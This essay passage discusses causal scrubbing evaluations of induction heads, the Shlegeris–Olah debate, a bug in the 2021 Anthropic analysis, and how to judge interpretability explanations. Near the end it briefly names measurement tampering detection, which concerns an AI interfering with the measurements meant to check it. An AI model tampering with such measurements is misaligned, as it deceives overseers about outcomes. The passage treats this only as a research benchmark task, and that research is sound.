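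In a later comment reviewing the whole project, Shlegeris was more definite, writing that the experiments had shown that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". The comment dates from December 2023 or later, because it refers to a dialogue published that month in which Shlegeris took part, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The negative results helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research within a few months. Shlegeris was glad of this, but still thought Redwood's metric was by far the most reasonable one.

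These comments don't contradict each other. A score can show that an explanation is incomplete without showing how much the missing part matters.

In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris also suggested the more modest reading that the method computes a prediction the hypothesis makes. The textbook hypothesis then predicts an average loss of 0.194 on Redwood's selected tokens, and the fourth refinement predicts 0.167. The model's actual loss is 0.160. This reading avoids treating 86% as a share of the truth, but you still need another standard to decide whether an error of 0.007 is large.

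Strictly speaking, both predictions are wrong. Redwood Research acknowledged that it was inconsistent to allow a swap only if the hypothesis treats the two inputs as exactly equivalent, yet accept hypotheses that lose some performance. The researchers had experimented with a generalised version of the algorithm in which a hypothesis specifies how likely each swap should be. That would let a researcher make explicitly approximate claims, but some basic questions remained open, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

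### Olah's defence of the 2021 account

In a 2023 online exchange, Shlegeris and Olah discussed whether the 2021 account described the induction heads in general or only part of what they do on certain texts. Shlegeris cited the causal scrubbing results as evidence that the heads also do other things. Olah moderately disagreed, for several reasons.

The paper presented K-composition with a previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head, and it mentioned that other models match on more than one token. Olah said the team had always thought induction heads could do this. The paper had also introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was no surprise either.

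Olah then distinguished between describing one function imprecisely and overlooking a second function. Suppose you call a neuron a golden retriever detector and later find that it responds to floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds. Your theory was wrong, but the neuron still detects one thing. According to Olah, Redwood had mostly refined the description of the induction heads in this way and had not shown that the heads do many unrelated things.

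Olah acknowledged that the heads might do a little besides induction. Models can pack several functions into the same components, which researchers call superposition, but Olah expected each important function to have a mostly dedicated head if the model has room. Researchers can still use a mostly single-purpose head to learn which functions the model has, and other circuits that share the head interfere only mildly with the analysis. A component that turns out to do mainly something else on a wider range of texts is a much bigger problem.

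Olah welcomed Redwood's work on the details but objected to people citing it as evidence against the 2021 paper and the idea that models contain single-purpose parts people can understand.

The later results support much of this. Redwood's three-token window is consistent with longer matches, and the parroting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed for head 1.5 is a form of general copying. But Elhage and colleagues had made a stronger claim about their own example, writing that the induction heads they found were "totally reliant on a previous token head" to determine where to attend. Olah acknowledged that he had believed the head in their two-layer model used only a single matching term. So the "only" in the textbook hypothesis matches what the team concluded about this model, though it misrepresents what they expected of induction heads in general.

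Shlegeris conceded that the scrubbing results probably "aren't actually about the question we were talking about", which was whether the heads also have unrelated functions. He seems right about the 2022 figures, because Redwood selected tokens after which induction helps, and the experiment therefore had little chance of detecting what the heads do elsewhere. The 2023 test covered all tokens, and its final hypothesis explained 73.5% of the heads' effect using only a few tokens around the possible match. This is better evidence for Olah's view, but it isn't conclusive, because the heads could also use those tokens for something other than induction.

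Olah's evidence that these heads mainly do induction came from informally looking at their behaviour on many random examples, which Olah said was not a very rigorous check.

### The error in the 2021 analysis

In the same exchange, Olah admitted that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in its two-layer model because of a bug in a library Olah had written. The 2021 paper's page now includes a correction by Olah that explains what went wrong.

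The team had wanted to measure how strongly each second-layer head reads each first-layer head's output. For K-composition, this depends on the size of the matrix product $W_Q^\top W_K P$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the second-layer head and $P$ is the product of the first-layer head's output and value matrices. They measured size using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

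To save computing time, the library changed the order of the matrices. This is legitimate for some quantities. The trace of a product, for example, is the same for $AB$ and $BA$, and so are the nonzero eigenvalues. The Frobenius norm, however, can change completely:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \|AB\|_F=0,\quad \|BA\|_F=1$$

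In effect, the library computed the norm of a product such as $W_K P\, W_Q^\top$. According to the correction, this measures how much the induction head builds its query from the same directions that the previous-token head moved its data into. An induction head should do that, so the faulty measure was large for the textbook connection and filtered out most others, which made the model look simpler than it was.

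In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggested the same role for head 0.6 in Redwood's model. Because the Anthropic team examined the weights of one model and Redwood replaced activations in another, the two findings together make it more likely that matching on several tokens is a normal feature of induction heads.

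The bug affected only this one diagram, so it does not undermine the eigenvalue evidence that the matching term exists and has the right sign. But it removed the main reason for thinking the paper's own model contained only the minimal circuit.

### Which texts an explanation has to cover

Shlegeris and Olah disagreed more deeply about whether researchers should explain a model's behaviour on a particular set of texts. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can understand a model without considering the data it runs on, and gave a one-layer model as an example.

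Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as collections of simple rules called bigrams and skip-trigrams, which they thought you could read directly from the weights. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if X appeared earlier and the current token is Y, then Z becomes more likely". Shlegeris's counterexample has only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the letter after Q. A, B, C and D each appear in one text that ends in T and one that ends in F, so knowing only the first letter or only the second doesn't help. No sum of skip-trigrams can therefore solve the task.

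A single layer with two heads can do this. One head gives B a very high attention score, C and D a score of zero, and A and Q very low scores. If the text contains B, this head attends to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and raises the logit of T for C and of F for D. The other head attends to A and writes nothing if the text contains A. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and raises the logit of F for C and of T for D.

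In the first head, C makes T more likely only when B is absent, because attention weights sum to one and a high score for one token takes weight away from the others. You would miss this if you looked only at what the head does with C. What the rule for C contributes in practice therefore depends on how often B occurs. Similarly, a match on "urs" brings an induction head's attention to "ley" only if the match's score is high relative to the scores of all the other tokens in the text.

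Participants in REMIX, a Redwood research programme, studied how well skip-trigrams and bigrams describe a real one-layer language model. In Shlegeris's summary, they describe it somewhat, but not excellently.

Olah found the counterexample useful, but saw it as competition between skip-trigrams, like proteins competing to bind to the same target. You can describe the proteins with a table of binding strengths, or with a list of which proteins block which others in practice. The list is simpler, but the table lets you predict what happens when you combine proteins that don't normally meet.

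Olah prefers explanations of models that resemble the table of binding strengths, because the aim is to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied. An explanation that holds only on narrow data worried Olah more than one that is general but incomplete. Olah had once looked only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic. He quickly found interesting patterns, but his explanation failed on the full training data, where the components often did mainly other things. Olah noted that this investigation was casual and much less rigorous than causal scrubbing.

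Redwood's method, by contrast, defines a behaviour as an average over a stated dataset. A reader asked whether one could also make changes that *should* alter the behaviour and check that they do. A Redwood researcher replied that such changes might push the model far outside its normal range, where a correct explanation of its normal behaviour could fail the test. Another Redwood researcher partly agreed with Olah, and doubted that studying a large model on a narrow task is much better than training a small model on that task and interpreting it. Olah might even prefer the small model, because a large one probably has other circuits that overlap with the one under study and could become active on other texts.

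Olah's worry applies less to the induction experiment than to the arithmetic example, because Redwood tested its model on the same kind of text as its training data. But filtering the tokens made a large difference, since the 2023 score was 76% on the selected tokens and 44% on all tokens. The scores also don't show whether the same explanation would hold on computer code or a foreign language. The 2021 experiments on random tokens are better evidence that induction works on unfamiliar text, but they aren't better evidence of how it works.

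### Whether the bar is too high

Commenting on Redwood Research's post, Neel Nanda welcomed the attempt to make interpretability more rigorous, but worried that causal scrubbing "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a real circuit. Nanda did not elaborate, but the way the scores combine gives some support to this concern.

In Redwood's 2022 tests, the separate scores for queries, keys and values roughly multiplied to give the joint score. If that holds, three equal scores would each have to be about 98.3% for the joint score to reach Shlegeris's 95% threshold. The fourth refinement recovered 97% for queries and 97% for values, which would pass on their own, but the joint score was 86%. An explanation with twenty parts, each scoring 99%, would score about 82%. A fixed threshold is therefore harder to meet for a detailed explanation of a large mechanism than for a short explanation of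 a small one. The scores did not multiply this way in the 2023 test, so these calculations are only a rough guide.

Lawrence Chan, another of the method's developers, pointed out that explanations of very small models have passed. Chan wrote a separate implementation to check published explanations of models that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and of related models that combine elements of a mathematical group. The modular arithmetic results "held up quite well". Two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their answers to a set of interpretability puzzles.

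These cases show that a good explanation can meet the standard, so a low score isn't just a product of the method. They are weaker evidence about language models, because a network trained only on modular addition performs one task, whereas even a two-layer model of web text has to use the same sixteen heads for names, punctuation, grammar and much else. Chan also agreed that few people use causal scrubbing partly because it keeps showing that explanations are unfaithful or incomplete. Shlegeris added that the method is somewhat annoying to implement, and that researchers have little incentive to adopt a test that makes their explanations look bad.

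The comments on Greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue contain a similar argument about a threshold of 99%. Rohin Shah observed that researchers don't reach 99% loss recovered, even for a piece of a model's behaviour, with a meaningfully sparse explanation (one limited to a small part of the model). John Wentworth considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard and thought some purposes might need a standard much closer to 100%. But he thought researchers could find something useful before explaining a whole mechanism. Finding a small set of variables that almost fully determines some other part of the system already helps, because it rules out many possible explanations at once.

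By that standard, Redwood's 97% for queries may be more useful than one would guess from the joint score. Researchers trying to explain the heads further can largely ignore all but three tokens on the query side, even if they don't know exactly what the heads do with those three.

### Existence, main contribution and completeness

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the textbook mechanism exists in trained models, that it contributes more than anything else to what induction heads do, and that it is all they do.

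The 35% score supports the claim that the mechanism exists. After the textbook scrub, only one term in the attention score has information from the right text on both sides. If that term did nothing, the heads could not find the right token, and the scrub's score should be close to zero, apart from any effect of the baseline. A low score would not have disproved the mechanism's existence, because a real mechanism can make a small contribution.

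Such positive results still need a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce similar artefacts. One control is to repeat an analysis on a network with random weights. Sam Marks did this with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's activations into meaningful features. Most features from the random network had no apparent meaning, unlike those from the trained one. Redwood's score is partly protected from this problem, because a network whose heads don't help with prediction has no gap in loss to recover.

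Whether the mechanism accounts for most of what the heads do depends on what you include in it. If the heads may use only plain token embeddings and a single previous-token head, the mechanism recovers 35% on the selected tokens, which is hard to call most of the effect. If the mechanism is the general rule of matching the current token with the one before the candidate, by whatever route the tokens arrive, the first refinement is the better test, and it recovers 62%. On all tokens and with the stricter 2023 measure, the figures are 28.2% and 48.6%. None of these figures is a true share, because resampling feeds the heads misleading information and several routes can do the same work. They make it plausible that the matching rule is the largest single part of what the heads do, but they don't prove it.

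The scores are most informative about the claim that an explanation is complete. A complete explanation should score about 100%, and the textbook hypothesis scores far lower. The refined hypotheses are also incomplete, or at least wrong about some of the swaps they allow.

Shlegeris mainly argued that the explanation was incomplete, while Olah defended the claims that induction heads exist and make the main contribution, so both can be largely right about the heads. They disagree about whether a mostly right explanation is good enough, which we can't determine from the percentages.

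### Judging an explanation by what you can do with it

Shlegeris proposed that researchers still look for explanations with high causal scrubbing scores, but judge the project by whether the results help with a further task. Such tasks include constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model go wrong, and distinguishing cases in which a model gives similar answers by different mechanisms. Shlegeris compared this to how companies train language models to predict web text but judge them largely by whether they write plausible text.

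The textbook account of induction heads implies that a false precedent can mislead the model, as "Newport Folk" did before "Newport Jazz". For such a test, a researcher could write a few hundred texts with conflicting precedents, such as "Dursley" and "Bursar", and count how often each account predicts the model's mistake.

Redwood's refined hypotheses don't yet predict which precedent the model will follow or which tokens the heads copy badly. Fabien Roger found large differences in how well a similar model copies different tokens, and someone looking for adversarial examples would want to know about those differences. The rise from 35% to 86% therefore brought less progress on this task than a reader might assume.

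An explanation can also have a high average score and still fail on the cases that matter most. Suppose it is perfect on 999 texts out of 1,000 and recovers nothing on the last one. If every text has the same gap in loss, the explanation scores 99.9%. It would account for ordinary performance very well, but it would be useless for finding a rare dangerous behaviour that only the last text triggers.

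Other uses may not require people to understand the explanation. Redwood Research had hoped that a descendant of causal scrubbing could help with relaxed adversarial training, which tries to prevent bad behaviour that random testing is unlikely to find. This requires an automatic way to evaluate arguments about a model's internals, but people don't need to be able to read those arguments. Responding to Shlegeris's review, Thomas Kwa similarly asked whether a sparse circuit without labels could still be useful for some practical task. Someone replied that they had no strong opinion and that it would depend on the model and on how small the circuit had to be.

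*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposes measuring usefulness more directly and comparing interpretability with other methods on the same task. The comparison matters because an explanation could help to find adversarial examples and still do worse than an automated search that ignores the model's internals. In the later review, Shlegeris recommended two tasks for any research that uses a model's internals. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the aim is for a stronger model to outperform the weaker supervisor that trains it. In measurement tampering detection, the aim is to tell whether measurements look good because the outcome is good or because the AI has interfered with them.

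By July 2025, Nanda, who then led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In an interview that month with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety.

Research on scores has mostly addressed other questions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, treats locating mechanisms precisely and validating them causally as the key goal of much of the field. It covers localisation (finding the parts of a model responsible for a task) and featurisation (finding useful ways to divide up the model's activations). Such a benchmark can show that one method finds more faithful circuits than another, but not that those circuits are more useful.

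The 2025 and 2026 circuit studies discussed in earlier sections also measure how faithful, complete or unique a circuit is. None of them compares explanations of the same behaviour to check whether those with higher completeness scores are better for predicting failures or detecting tampering. Until someone does this, there is no empirical basis for choosing 86%, 95% or 99% as the threshold for a good enough explanation.
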